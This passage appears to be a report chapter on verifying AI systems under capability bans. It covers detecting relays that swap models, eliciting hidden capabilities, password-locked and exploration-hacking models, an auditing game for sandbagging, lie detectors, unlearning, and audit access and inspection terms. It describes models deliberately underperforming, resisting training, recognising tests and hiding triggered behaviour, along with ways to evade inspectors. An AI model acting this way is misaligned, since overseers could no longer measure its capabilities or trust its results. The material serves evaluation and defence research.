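In *Contagious Fingerprints*, Tian (2026) studied a relay that switches models in the middle of a conversation. Each new message resends everything before it, so later turns cost the most. Switching to a cheaper model after the fourth of eight turns cut the bill by 52% to 61%. It also made the substitute harder to recognise, because a model that continues another model's conversation picks up its style. A program that recognises writing style detected DeepSeek being passed off as Claude Sonnet 97% of the time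 when DeepSeek had written all the replies, but only 72% after a switch.

Long conversations also cause false alarms. When Tian asked Google's Gemma model for a random digit, it answered "3" in 94% of fresh conversations but "7" in 77% of long ones. A random-number test calibrated on fresh conversations flagged the genuine Gemma model in every long session.

Tian's solution, LINEUP, compares replies to the same conversation. At each turn under examination, the auditor sends the full history to the official model four times, then ranks the relay's reply among these four reference replies by how closely it resembles the official model's writing. If the relay is honest, all five replies come from the same source, so the relay's reply has a one in five chance of ranking last. A single turn is therefore weak evidence, but a substitute tends to rank low repeatedly. After four turns, the method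 caught 81% of substitutions and wrongly flagged 5.6% of honest sessions, at a cost of about $0.45 for Claude Sonnet. The auditor has to collect the reference replies at about the same time as the relay's. In an earlier run with a delay of two to four days, the test rejected 3 of 24 honest sessions.

A relay that recognises test queries can pass the test by sending them to the genuine model. Tian trained a simple program that spotted 98% of common test questions, including requests for random numbers, while mistaking 1% of ordinary requests for tests. It spotted none of the questions about obscure facts before it was given an example, and 40% after it was given one. LINEUP has an advantage against such relays because it examines ordinary conversation and sends its extra queries only to the official model.

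### What a match leaves open

A service that passes these tests behaves like the declared model, but it may still differ from the system that inspectors approved. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) describe their test as a check of behaviour rather than weights. It uses 250 short multiple-choice requests and costs less than five cents. If it finds a difference, it can't show whether the cause is a substituted model, a hidden system prompt, a search tool or some other change in how the company runs the model.

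More sensitive tests would not fully solve this. To avoid false alarms, a test has to pass services that make honest changes to their system prompts and settings, so it will also pass services that make dishonest changes of the same kind. The version of LINEUP that judges writing style seldom rejected a service for adding a system prompt. That suits customers who worry about paying for the wrong model, but an inspector enforcing a ban on help with weapons may care a great deal about the system prompt, the tools the model can use and the filter that blocks dangerous answers. A company could show inspectors a model with a filter and give selected customers the same model without one, and the two would match on every question about obscure facts.

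Tests that do react to such changes will also flag innocent companies. Mei and colleagues tested a provider that openly adds its own system prompt, and flagged it in 79% of audits on short answers and 99% on long ones. Zhang and colleagues compared companies that served the same freely available model and could tell the companies apart in 14 of 15 pairs, apparently because of quantization and software differences. A mismatch is therefore mainly a reason to ask the company for an explanation.

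The substitutes in these experiments were also mostly other released models. A company trying to evade a ban might instead fine-tune the approved model for the forbidden task. The fine-tuned model could retain the same obscure facts and the same biases when generating random numbers, so it might pass the tests.

Inspectors who are checking the developer itself also need a reference to compare answers against. A relay's customer can use the developer's official service, but these inspectors can't, because that service is what they are checking. The methods of Fang and colleagues and of Miao and colleagues would work with answers stored on the day of the approved test. API-TAIL needs the weights, and LINEUP needs the approved model to be running at the time of the check.

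### Averages and rare behaviours

Random queries measure frequent behavior well. With 400 applications, the loan inspector can estimate the gap to within about 0.1 whether the bank has ten thousand customers or ten million, and quadrupling the sample would halve the error.

Many restricted capabilities are much harder to detect, because the forbidden behaviour may be extremely rare. Suppose a model does something forbidden on one input in a million. The formula for finding a substitute also applies here, using that rate as the probability that a query reveals the behaviour. For a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, the inspector needs ln(20) × 1,000,000 queries, or about three million. At one query per second, this takes 35 days. An inspector testing a drone would need three million different scenes, each costing far more to produce than a line of text.

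If an inspector sends three million queries and never sees a particular behaviour, they can be 95% confident that it occurs on less than about one input in a million. A service that handles 100 million queries a day could still produce the behaviour almost 100 times a day.

These figures assume that the inspector's queries resemble those of real users and that the inspector recognises the behaviour when it appears. They don't apply to deliberately hidden functions. If a function responds only to a password of eight random letters, ordinary queries will practically never contain the right one, because there are about 209 billion possibilities.

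When behaviour isn't hidden behind a password, inspectors can do much better than random sampling by choosing what to ask. The 2024 theorem doesn't rule this out, since it concerns differences between averages. Someone checking a ban on help with chemical weapons would learn more from a hundred well-chosen questions about nerve agents than from a million about recipes and holidays.

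## Can tests show that an AI model lacks a capability?

Suppose an inspector is enforcing a ban on AI models that can help build chemical weapons. The company has supplied the right model and not a substitute. The inspector asks it a hundred well-chosen questions about nerve agents, and none of the answers would help anyone. There are at least four possible explanations:

- The model lacks the knowledge or skill.
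- The model has the ability but refuses, because its developer trained it to turn such requests down.
- The model is sandbagging, so its answers are worse than it could give.
- The model could do the task with a better prompt, a search tool or a little further training.

A refusal is at least easy to recognise. The other three explanations can all produce the same wrong answer.

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes exhibiting a capability from possessing it. A model exhibits a capability if it gives good answers to a representative set of questions. It possesses the capability if some prompt would make it do so without supplying the ability itself. For example, an evaluator testing whether a model can translate French may ask it to imitate a professional translator, but may not paste a dictionary into the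 prompt. By this definition, an ability that appears only after further training doesn't count. A ban would probably have to cover such an ability, at least if other people will be able to train the model.

### How evaluators bring out what a model can do

Elicitation is the effort to find the most a model can do. A thorough attempt goes roughly like this:

1. Evaluators choose tasks with known answers. Nobody wants the model to design a real weapon, so they test knowledge and skills that such work would require.
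2. They get past refusals, either by asking the developer for a version without refusal training or by training the model to comply.
3. They vary the prompt, include worked examples and allow several attempts.
4. They add tools, such as a search engine, and software that lets the model work through a task in many steps.
5. They fine-tune the model on demonstrations, which are correct worked answers. If nobody can write these, they can use reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many answers and the training strengthens whatever scored well.
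6. They measure the best set-up again on new questions. With sixteen prompts to choose from, the winner usually owes part of its score to luck.

These steps can matter more than the choice of model. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), the evaluation nonprofit METR found in 2024 that, on some tasks that require a model to take many actions, differences in elicitation affected the results much more than differences between model versions did. *Frontier Lag* argues that a statement about a model's capabilities describes only one test configuration unless it specifies the elicitation used.

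Elicitation gives only a lower bound on a model's capability. If the best attempt scores 40%, the model can score at least 40%, and a better prompt might later raise the score to 60%. To show that the model lacks a capability, an inspector needs an upper bound. Failed attempts provide one only if there is reason to think the same methods would have worked on a capable model.

Researchers have looked for such reasons by hiding an ability in a model on purpose and checking whether various methods recover it.

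### Recovering an ability that researchers have hidden

In 2024 Greenblatt and colleagues trained password-locked models, which answer as well as they can when the prompt contains a password and otherwise imitate a much weaker model. Without the password, one coding model with 7 billion weights produced answers like those of a model with 1 billion. The researchers could use the password to confirm that the ability was still there, then try to bring it out without it.

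Fine-tuning on a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance on tasks with long answers, such as writing code or solving maths problems. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because each answer contains little information. Fine-tuning on one subject usually restored performance in other locked subjects too, even when each subject had its own password.

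The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. Greenblatt and colleagues recovered less of the hidden ability when the demonstrations came from a weaker model that often made mistakes, however many demonstrations they used. This is a problem for tests of very capable models, because nobody can write good demonstrations of an ability that no human expert has, and a model may be hiding such an ability.

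Reinforcement learning needs only someone who can recognise a good answer, but it was less reliable. It recovered most of the coding ability. It did worse in maths because the locked model imitated a model that almost never solved a problem, so there were few good answers to reinforce.

Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration Hacking*, showed that models can also learn to resist reinforcement learning by consistently avoiding the answers it would reward. They built such models from Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion weights, and tested countermeasures. Fine-tuning on good examples restored performance where reinforcement learning had failed. On questions about hazardous biology, ten training steps raised accuracy from 80% to 98%. On coding problems, the most resistant model took about 100 steps to recover. The researchers took the coding examples from a smaller model, with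 4 billion weights, and kept only its high-quality answers. Good examples therefore don't always have to come from a stronger model, provided that someone can pick out the correct ones.

Jang and colleagues also had another AI model read the answers and rate how suspicious they were. The ratings reliably distinguished the locked models from smaller models that were simply bad at the task. The researchers call this encouraging but expected, since their models reasoned openly about underperforming and had learned to do so through narrow fine-tuning.

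### The auditing game

In all these experiments, the people trying to recover the ability knew it was there, but an inspector doesn't know whether a model has a hidden ability and also has to avoid accusing honest developers. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, studied this harder problem with two outside partners. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest in which a red team prepared five models and a blue team had to work out which were sandbagging.

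Two of the five models were sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming. Cedar did so on many tests, and Oak only on hacking exercises. The other three did not sandbag, but the red team had given two of them odd habits to attract suspicion and had padded the third to look bigger than it was. The blue team had 160 person-hours to investigate without training the models, then another 80 in which it could train them. To win, it had to put the probability of sandbagging at 90% or more for both Cedar and Oak, and at 50% or less for each of the other three.

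| Model | What it was | Blue team's probability of sandbagging, without training | With training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagged on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagged on hacking exercises | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest, overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest, sometimes switched languages | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest, a small model padded to look larger | 95% | 95% |

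Without training, the blue team judged one of the five models correctly. It flagged all three honest models and wrote that Cedar was the only model it was confident should be deployed. With training, it judged two correctly. Tossing a coin for each model would have got 2.5 right on average.

Judging the models by their answers led the blue team to miss a model that was hiding capabilities and suspect one that wasn't. The red team had trained Cedar to imitate a real, weaker model, so its mistakes looked ordinary for a model of that ability. Yew was a copy of the blue team's small trusted reference model, with added layers that did nothing. The blue team found Yew's behaviour suspicious because they expected a model of its apparent size to do better. An inspector who expects a powerful model could easily make the same mistake.

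Changing the prompt worked no better. The blue team expected this to greatly improve only the sandbaggers' performance, but honest models often improved as much or more, even when the prompts had nothing to do with the task.

The most useful method that didn't involve training the tested model was a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity. The blue team trained its probes to distinguish honest from dishonest statements. The probes gave clearly raised readings on Cedar across many tests, but they also reacted to Baobab's double negatives. The team didn't trust the readings enough to act on them.

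Fine-tuning on a single correct demonstration restored the full ability of both sandbaggers. The blue team ran out of time to try it on Oak's hacking exercises, so the researchers did so afterwards. Training raised Oak's score on those exercises by 35 percentage points, while the password raised it by only 13. Baobab, which was hiding nothing, gained 10 points from training on a set of difficult science questions. A large gain after training is therefore a poor measure of how much a model was hiding.

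The demonstration also had to come from the task on which the model was sandbagging. Cedar improved widely after training on almost any of the tests, but training Oak on other tasks didn't raise its hacking score. Training the models to stop refusing harmful requests, which had worked in earlier research, didn't bring out the hidden ability in either model.

Taylor and colleagues conclude that removing sandbagging may be easier than detecting it, and recommend that developers train models on the task itself before measuring their performance. This is more encouraging for an inspector than the score of two out of five suggests, because compliance with a ban on a capability depends on how well the model can perform after a serious effort to bring out its ability. The inspector can measure that without deciding whether the first, lower score was deliberate. Accusing a developer of cheating would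 still require deciding that, and the game gives little reason for confidence that an inspector could. The game also had only one blue team and ten models (counting an easier trial game), too few to provide reliable error rates.

### Looking for signs that a model is holding back

Training a model takes more access than many evaluators have, so researchers are still looking for an easier warning sign. One idea, which Taylor and colleagues credit to Tice and colleagues (2024), is to add random noise to the weights. Noise normally makes a model perform worse, but in a sandbagging model it may disrupt whatever causes the underperformance before it does much damage to the ability, and the score then rises.

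When Taylor and colleagues tried this after the game, the best score with noise averaged 1.09 times the normal score on tasks where a model was sandbagging and 1.04 times where it was not. Individual results varied by more than this difference. In models that had only been told to underperform, noise roughly doubled the score. Noise also exposed the locked models of Jang and colleagues, so it may detect simple forms of sandbagging well but careful ones poorly.

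Another idea comes from psychologists who test whether patients are faking memory loss. Someone who guesses on 100 four-way multiple-choice questions will get about 25 right. A score of 10 would happen by luck less than once in a thousand tries, so a person who scores 10 probably knows many of the answers and is avoiding them. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) tried this on models with 7 to 9 billion weights that were told to underperform. It didn't work because the models tended to favour certain answer positions instead of avoiding the right answers.

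The pattern of mistakes can be informative even when the total is unremarkable. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, used a standard method from educational testing, in which the probability that a model passes an item is

1 / (1 + e^(-a(θ - b)))

where θ is the model's ability, b the item's difficulty and a how sharply the item separates strong from weak models. They estimated these values from the answers of up to 192 models. A model that fails easy items and passes hard ones then stands out. With the threshold set to flag 10% of ordinary models, the method caught at least 80% of cases in which a model had instructions to change its behaviour on only some of the items. It missed most cases in which the model did so on every item, since that looks like a different level of ability. Catching those requires an earlier measurement of the same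 model. The experiment also used a test of whether models refuse harmful requests, with instructions to be extra cautious, so it's unclear how well the method would detect hidden skills.

A false-alarm rate of 10% is high for an inspection. Suppose 5 of 100 models are sandbagging and the method flags 4 of them. It will also flag 9 or 10 of the other 95, so about 70% of the models it flags won't be sandbagging. The method could still be a good way to choose which models to examine more closely.

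Inspectors could also ask a model whether it is holding back, and use a lie detector on the reply. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) tested four detectors in *Did you lie?*. They trained 13 models to have hidden behaviours, including some that do badly on maths questions in English but normally in other languages. Three of the detectors rely on a model's internal activity or on the probabilities it gives to different replies. When models had been told to lie, these three had a median balanced accuracy of 0.81 to 0.85, where 0.5 is chance. On the trained models this fell to between 0.50 and 0.65. The fourth detector, an AI judge that reads the model's written reasoning, reached 0.82, partly because the researchers had selected models whose reasoning stated the hidden belief.

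Cooney and colleagues also found a calibration error in a well-known earlier result. The original paper reported that a probe caught at least 96% of lies with 1% false alarms, but the corrected figure is 73.2%. The research overview in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) notes that probe performance varies between models and carries over poorly from one type of deception to another.

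A more ambitious approach is to find the signal inside a model that makes it underperform. Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026) propose in *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* that early layers of a locked network write this signal and a later layer reads it before the network produces an answer. Resetting the signal between those two points should restore the answer the model would otherwise give. In tests on three models with 7 or 8 billion weights, this restored the ability in 28 of 33 runs, with a median recovery of 96%. It failed on another type of lock, which alters the network's internal state across many layers.

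An inspector couldn't yet use this as a test. Tan and colleagues found the signal by comparing the model's internal state when it was answering honestly with its state when it was sandbagging, and an inspector who could tell these apart would already know whether the model was hiding a capability. They also developed a second method that worked on the more difficult lock, but it starts from the model's internal record of the password.

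### Do these results apply to models nobody built for an experiment?

Researchers deliberately built the sandbagging into every model discussed so far. Taylor and colleagues warn that results from such models could make sandbagging look either harder or easier to deal with than it would be in a model that decided for itself to underperform. That model might have to reason about underperforming in writing, where a reader could notice. But it might also adapt to attempts to elicit its capabilities, which a password-locked model doesn't do, so it is less certain that fine-tuning would work as well on it.

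The objection is weaker if the inspector is mainly worried about a dishonest developer, who could install the behaviour just as the red team did. The game is then fairly realistic, and the inspector should give a lot of weight to how poorly reading answers and changing prompts worked.

There is less evidence about models that sandbag on their own initiative. Cooney and colleagues point out that researchers have no real examples of the highly capable, misaligned models that would matter most. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Alex Mallen of the nonprofit Redwood Research says there is now pretty strong evidence that current AIs are not gaming their tasks for any very long-term goal. Mallen also says it is very difficult to ensure that results are informative outside the specific settings of the test. One reason is that recent models increasingly recognise tests,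 and evaluators worry that the models then change their behaviour to pass.

Elicitation also works better for broad abilities than for planted behaviour that appears only in response to a rare trigger. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, judge that basic triggers of this kind are already feasible and that all the main defences are underdeveloped. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in 2022 that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, whoever trains a model can plant behaviour that no efficient test of its answers will find.

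### Hiding an ability and removing it

To comply with a ban, a developer can train the model to refuse, try to remove the knowledge from a finished model (unlearning), or keep the relevant texts out of the training data. All three can give the same low score on a test.

The differences appear under further training. Refusal training is easy to undo, and Greenblatt and colleagues cite growing evidence that many unlearning methods also hide an ability rather than remove it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that safeguards added to a finished model have generally held up poorly against more than a few dozen steps of training aimed at undoing them.

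Researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch after removing texts about dual-use biology from the training data. The models substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. But the models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, such as through a search tool. An inspector who tests such a model without tools could therefore get a reassuring result that doesn't apply when the model has a search engine.

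Resisting 10,000 steps of training is a big improvement, but that much training takes little computing. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six calculations per weight per token, so 10,000 steps would need roughly 12 billion billion calculations, which one high-end AI chip could do in about nine hours. For a state or a well-funded group, collecting suitable text would probably be harder than paying for the computing.

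The amount of training needed can still help an inspector tell whether an ability was hidden or absent. Success after one demonstration suggests that the model already had the ability, since a single worked answer can't teach a model to program. If it takes millions of tokens of training on the subject, the model may have learned the ability from them. There is no sharp boundary between these cases, so the inspector needs a comparison, ideally a similar model that never had the ability and receives the same training.

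### When anyone can download the weights

If a model runs only on the developer's computers, the developer controls who can fine-tune it, and inspectors may be able to check that the weights haven't changed. Once the developer publishes the weights, anyone can copy them and train them further, and nobody can recall the copies. A test of the released model is therefore weak evidence of what it will be able to do a month later.

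The more relevant test is to retrain the model as a determined user would and measure the result. According to Jang and colleagues, Wallace and colleagues propose such a test, using reinforcement learning to estimate the worst that an open model could become. The inspector has to choose a training budget, and a small one could miss an ability that a user with more money would bring out. Filtering has a clear advantage here over refusal training and unlearning because it raises the budget needed to restore the ability.

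New tools and training methods will also appear after the release. A developer can respond by restricting a model on its own servers, but it cannot restrict copies that other people have downloaded. Tests of open-weight models therefore need a larger safety margin and should ideally take place before the weights are published.

### A claim that evaluators can defend

Evaluators can report how hard they tried to get a model to help with a weapon and how far it fell short, but they can't honestly certify that it is incapable of helping. For example, they might report that ten specialists spent 20 working days on a model, with search and coding tools, 500 expert demonstrations and 1,000 chip-hours of training. The best version completed 12% of the test tasks, and the evaluators had agreed beforehand that anything below 40% would be too little to give real help. The safety margin of 28 percentage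 points has to cover better prompts, tools and training that someone else might find, as well as errors in the 40% threshold.

The margin also has to allow for repeated attempts. If a model fails a task on all 100 independent attempts, its success rate could still be as high as 3%, at the usual 95% confidence. At that rate, a user who can recognise a good answer and tries 100 times would have about a 95% chance of getting at least one. Evaluators should therefore allow as many attempts as real users would have, or assume a lower threshold for harm.

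A claim that a model lacks a capability is much stronger if the evaluators also show that their methods can find hidden capabilities. They could ask someone else to hide a comparable capability in a similar model, then report whether they recovered it and how often they raised false alarms on models with nothing hidden. Even if the methods pass this test, the original model could still have a capability that is better hidden.

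Reporting how much effort went into a test also helps readers identify weak tests. According to NPR, OpenAI and the nonprofit SecureBio had agreed that SecureBio would have five business days to assess the biology capabilities of OpenAI's Astra model before release, but it received four. A voluntary standard adopted by several evaluation organisations says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment and disclosed the shortfall, so readers can see how little time it had. Evaluators should repeat the test whenever the developer retrains the model or gives it new tools, since either change could increase the model's capabilities enough to invalidate the earlier result.

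## What access does an inspector need, and what will be granted?

The inspected party usually decides what outsiders may see and do. More access makes it harder to hide a forbidden function, but it also exposes more of the inspected party's secrets, so each increase is harder to obtain. An evaluator who works by voluntary agreement can do little about restricted access except disclose it, as SecureBio could when it received four days of access instead of five.

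### Six kinds of access

The table compares six kinds of access to an AI model with the four ways of passing an inspection while keeping a forbidden function. The kinds of access are listed roughly by how reluctant companies are to grant them.

| Access | Function removed, then restored | Function inactive during the test | Another copy shown | Function ready but not installed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
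| Public interface | Yes, if checks continue | Rarely | Yes, by comparing answers | No |
| Unfiltered outputs | No | If a filter or refusal hides it | No | No |
| Weights examined on site | Yes, at a later visit | Sometimes | Yes, with proof of what is running | No |
| Permission to fine-tune | No | Usually | No | Shows how much training is missing |
| Training and deployment records | Yes, if complete | Sometimes | Yes, if complete | Yes, if complete |
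| Staff interviews | If someone talks | If someone talks | If someone talks | If someone talks |

An inspector who uses the public interface as an ordinary customer sees what the public gets. If the company restored a function after the official test, or supplied a different model for the test, the inspector can notice that the answers differ from the test results. This doesn't help with functions that only selected customers can reach, or with drones, which have no public interface.

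To get unfiltered outputs, the inspector asks the company to switch off the programs that block dangerous answers, and ideally to supply a version of the model without refusal training. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that auditors need such versions to estimate the worst that could happen if the safeguards failed. But the company has to prepare this version specially, so the inspector is testing something the public does not use. The result applies to the public model only if both have the same weights.

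An inspector with access to the weights can confirm that the inspected model is the one in public use. The inspector hashes the weights on site, compares the hash with attestations from the machines that serve the public, and can repeat the check months later. Searching the weights for a hidden function works less well, because probes like those in the auditing game of Taylor and colleagues can also react to honest models.

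Inspectors need permission to fine-tune the model because fine-tuning is the best remedy for a function that is present but inactive. It worked on both sandbagging models in that game. Fine-tuning also lets the inspector measure how much training it would take to add a missing capability. It can't show whether the company has already done that training and stored the result on another server.

An inspector needs the company's training and deployment records. Training records list the training runs and the resulting weights, and deployment records show which version ran where and when. Together they could reveal a version that disappeared just before the test and came back afterwards, or one that the company never declared. But the company keeps these records itself and may leave something out, even by accident.

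Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes such an accident. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which its models broke into real computer systems during security tests, and reported three. In August 2026, while assembling transcripts for the evaluator METR, it came across a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. METR's request was useful before METR had read any transcripts, because it led Anthropic to check its records again.

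Staff interviews could expose any of the four methods, much as leaks exposed Greyball and the Ad Library clean-up. Employees can also explain what an ambiguous record means. But an admission is much stronger evidence than a denial, because an employee who denies that a hidden version exists may be afraid for their job or not know about it.

### How much the auditor takes on trust

Brundage and colleagues combine these kinds of access into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which differ mainly in how much the auditor relies on the company's unchecked claims.

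- At AAL-1 (limited assurance), the auditor spends a few weeks or months testing one system from outside, and reads a few internal documents. The auditor takes the company's statements largely at face value, so the audit cannot detect intentional concealment.
- At AAL-2 (moderate assurance), the work takes months and covers the company's practices as well. Auditors get a partial view of the model's internals, samples of training logs and interviews with staff from several departments. They repeat some of the company's own tests and check that the model they examine is the one in use. They still assume that the parts they sampled are typical and that nobody is actively deceiving them.
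- At AAL-3 (high assurance), auditors stay for years, have white-box access to every model and may look into anything. Automated monitoring continues between their visits. They assume that the monitoring works as intended, and that at least one auditor is honest and competent.
- At AAL-4 (very high assurance), auditors check those assumptions too. Several teams work with no shared dependencies, take sample chips apart to look for tampering and arrive unannounced. Employees can earn a reward for reporting hidden computing, and specialists try to defeat the verification system itself.

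A company could pass an AAL-3 audit by corrupting the monitoring. For example, it could alter some chips to report approved work while training a forbidden model. AAL-3 auditors rely on the chips' reports, so they would see nothing wrong. AAL-4 auditors might find the alteration when they opened a sample of the chips. This is why Brundage and colleagues say that only AAL-4, the highest level, can rule out material deception, though they accept that even AAL-4 could miss a completely new method of evasion or an unknown flaw in well-studied cryptography.

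In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues recommended AAL-1 for all developers of leading models and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. They considered AAL-3 very difficult then and AAL-4 infeasible, but thought that AAL-3 might become possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if large investments began soon. Cost doesn't seem to be the main obstacle. They roughly estimated $300,000 to $600,000 for an AAL-1 audit and several million dollars a year for the top two levels.

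It is harder for auditors to be confident that nobody has withheld anything important, because what they are looking for may be very small. Someone can disable a safety feature with a simple change, or carry a model's weights out of a data centre on a USB stick. Auditors could narrow the possibilities by accounting for all the company's computing power and demanding proof of which training took place, but the techniques for this are immature. They would also have to monitor continuously, because a small change can take effect almost at once, and they would have to do all this without exposing the company's secrets.

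AAL-2 is well suited to finding negligence in a company that generally means to comply. An inspector who suspects deliberate cheating needs AAL-4, which nobody can yet carry out, and this is discouraging for anyone who wants to enforce a ban on a rival.

### Findings that expire

An audit report that was correct when the test was done can become misleading within weeks, while people are still quoting it. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose that each finding should list the conditions it depends on and lapse when one of them changes.

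If auditors found that a model gives no useful help with nerve agents, the certificate for that finding would identify the weights by hash and record the system prompt, filter settings and tools the model can use. If the company then connected the model to a new search engine, the certificate would lapse, or drop to a lower level, until someone had reviewed the change. Certificates could also have a fixed end date, in case nobody notices a change.

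Auditors would check different things at different intervals. How a company makes decisions changes slowly, so a thorough review once or twice a year may be enough. A new training run, a release or a serious incident would trigger a separate review. Software would monitor settings and the model's public behaviour all the time. There are precedents in other industries. For example, an aviation company whose operations change so much that it no longer meets the requirements has to apply for an amended certificate.

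An inspector's findings can become dated quickly. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low. METR published the review sixteen weeks later, on 5 November, along with a separate assessment of the situation in October, so readers did not have to rely on the older finding alone.

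The main difficulty is deciding which changes matter. A certificate tied to the hash of all the software would lapse with every bug fix. But ignoring small changes isn't safe, because a single setting may turn a legal drone into an illegal one. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that there is no consensus yet on what should trigger a new audit. For a restricted capability, a cautious rule would treat any change to the weights, the tools or the route by which commands reach the weapon as significant, and require the inspected party to show that the change is harmless.

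Expiry also gives the inspected party a reason not to report changes, since it loses its certificate if it does. The scheme therefore needs attestation or other monitoring to detect unreported changes.

### Terms that decide whether an inspection can be gamed

Inspectors with excellent access can still learn very little if the inspected party controls the timing or chooses what they examine.

Even an hour's notice is too long when inspecting software, so one solution is to station inspectors on site permanently. Brundage and colleagues point out that the United States already does this at its most important financial institutions and at nuclear power plants. A resident inspector needs no notice and would see much of what employees see, though a company or an army might object to that much access.

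Who picks the sample matters even more. Suppose 50 drones in a fleet of 1,000 carry a forbidden attack program. If the inspector picks 60 at random, the chance of finding at least one of the 50 is about 96%, but if the owner picks the 60, it can leave out all 50 and reduce that chance to zero. The inspector also needs a full list of the fleet, because the owner could otherwise leave those 50 off the list.

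When an evaluator sends queries through a special account, the account identifies them as test queries. Hiding them in a larger set of queries helps somewhat. Brundage and colleagues recommend secure test environments in which the company can't observe or influence the tests, and compare these with the facilities that regulators run for food, medical devices and car emissions. But Volkswagen's engineers could cheat on emissions tests without watching them, because the software in the car recognised the test. Similarly, a secure environment keeps the company from learning the questions, but the model may still detect that it is being tested.

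Repeat visits make it riskier for the inspected party to restore a function between inspections. They also let that party learn what inspectors look for, so inspectors need to vary their timing and their questions. A model trained on last year's test questions may do well on them and badly on new ones, or learn which questions to fail.

If the owner can change the software during an inspection, inspectors may examine one version in the morning and another in the afternoon. The rules could freeze all updates as soon as the owner is notified of the inspection, but an AI company could not accept a long freeze because it has to fix security flaws quickly. A more practical rule would require the company to log every change and keep a copy of each earlier version.

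### A precedent from chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, deals with a similar problem. A plant that makes pesticides may also be able to make nerve agents, and its owner has legitimate trade secrets. Inspectors routinely visit declared plants. They give most commercial plants 48 or 120 hours' notice, depending on the chemicals.

If a member state suspects another of cheating, it can request a challenge inspection of any site in that country, declared or not. The treaty organisation's Executive Council has 12 hours to block the request as frivolous or abusive, and needs three quarters of its members to do so. Otherwise the inspected state has no right to refuse. Article IX and the treaty's Verification Annex then set the following limits:

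| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| At least 12 hours before inspectors reach the country | The inspected state receives the request, which names the site |
| Up to 12 hours after arrival | It begins recording every vehicle that leaves the site |
| Up to 24 hours after arrival | It may propose a different boundary for the inspection |
| Up to 36 hours after arrival | It brings the inspectors to the edge of the site |
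| Up to 108 hours after arrival | It lets them in |

Most of the wait before entry is for negotiating the boundary, which can take 72 hours. The inspection may then last 84 hours, or longer if both sides agree.

An inspected state that uses every limit therefore has 120 hours, or five days, between a 12-hour notice and the inspectors' entry. That delay may be tolerable for chemicals, because production equipment is bulky, cleaning it may leave traces that a laboratory can detect, and a truck that removes it has to pass a gate. But an owner can delete a program in seconds and send a copy abroad over a cable. To use this model for software, states would have to start the record of exits when notice is given, and extend it to cover data leaving the network and changes to the software.

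Once inside, the inspectors get managed access, meaning the two sides negotiate what the inspectors may see. The inspected state may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and limit sample analysis to checking whether listed chemicals are present. It may also ask the inspectors to enter only a certain number of buildings, which they choose. If it keeps them out of a place, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that nothing forbidden happens there.

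Much of this would work for software. A test could report only whether a program contains a forbidden function, as the chemical analysis reports only whether a listed substance is present. Inspectors could choose which subsystems to open. An owner who kept one closed would have to offer other evidence, such as a proof that the subsystem cannot send commands to the weapon. But the treaty also lets the inspected state log off its computers and cover its electronic systems, which would hide the evidence in a software inspection.

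In the treaty's first 25 years, no state requested a challenge inspection. A government that requests one publicly accuses another of cheating, and will be embarrassed if the inspectors find nothing. With software, inspectors are quite likely to find nothing even if the accusation is true. Frequent routine visits, which involve no accusation, would probably be more useful.

### What METR saw at Anthropic

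No AI company has to admit inspectors on anything like these terms. METR's reviews of Anthropic in autumn 2026 are among the best-documented examples of the access a company grants voluntarily. They covered the company's own assessment of its risks and how fast its research is moving, not compliance with a ban.

METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based solely on the internal version of a report that Anthropic published in August. In the report, Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against their developers' intentions. Anthropic could redact the review or veto its publication, but it redacted nothing, and the review's conclusions stayed the same.

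Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to do such damage, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They thought the report fell far short of confidently ruling out misalignment, and they were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Examples missing from the public version also suggested to them that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would have thought, which is a good reason to let someone read the full version.

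METR had much more access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, Anthropic provided data over about 11 weeks. METR's list of what it saw, reproduced by the blogger thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, includes test scores for unreleased models, computing used in training, internal surveys and documents, and about 15 interviews with key staff. The interviews left out particularly sensitive topics, and in a few cases Anthropic withheld relevant information that it considered too sensitive.

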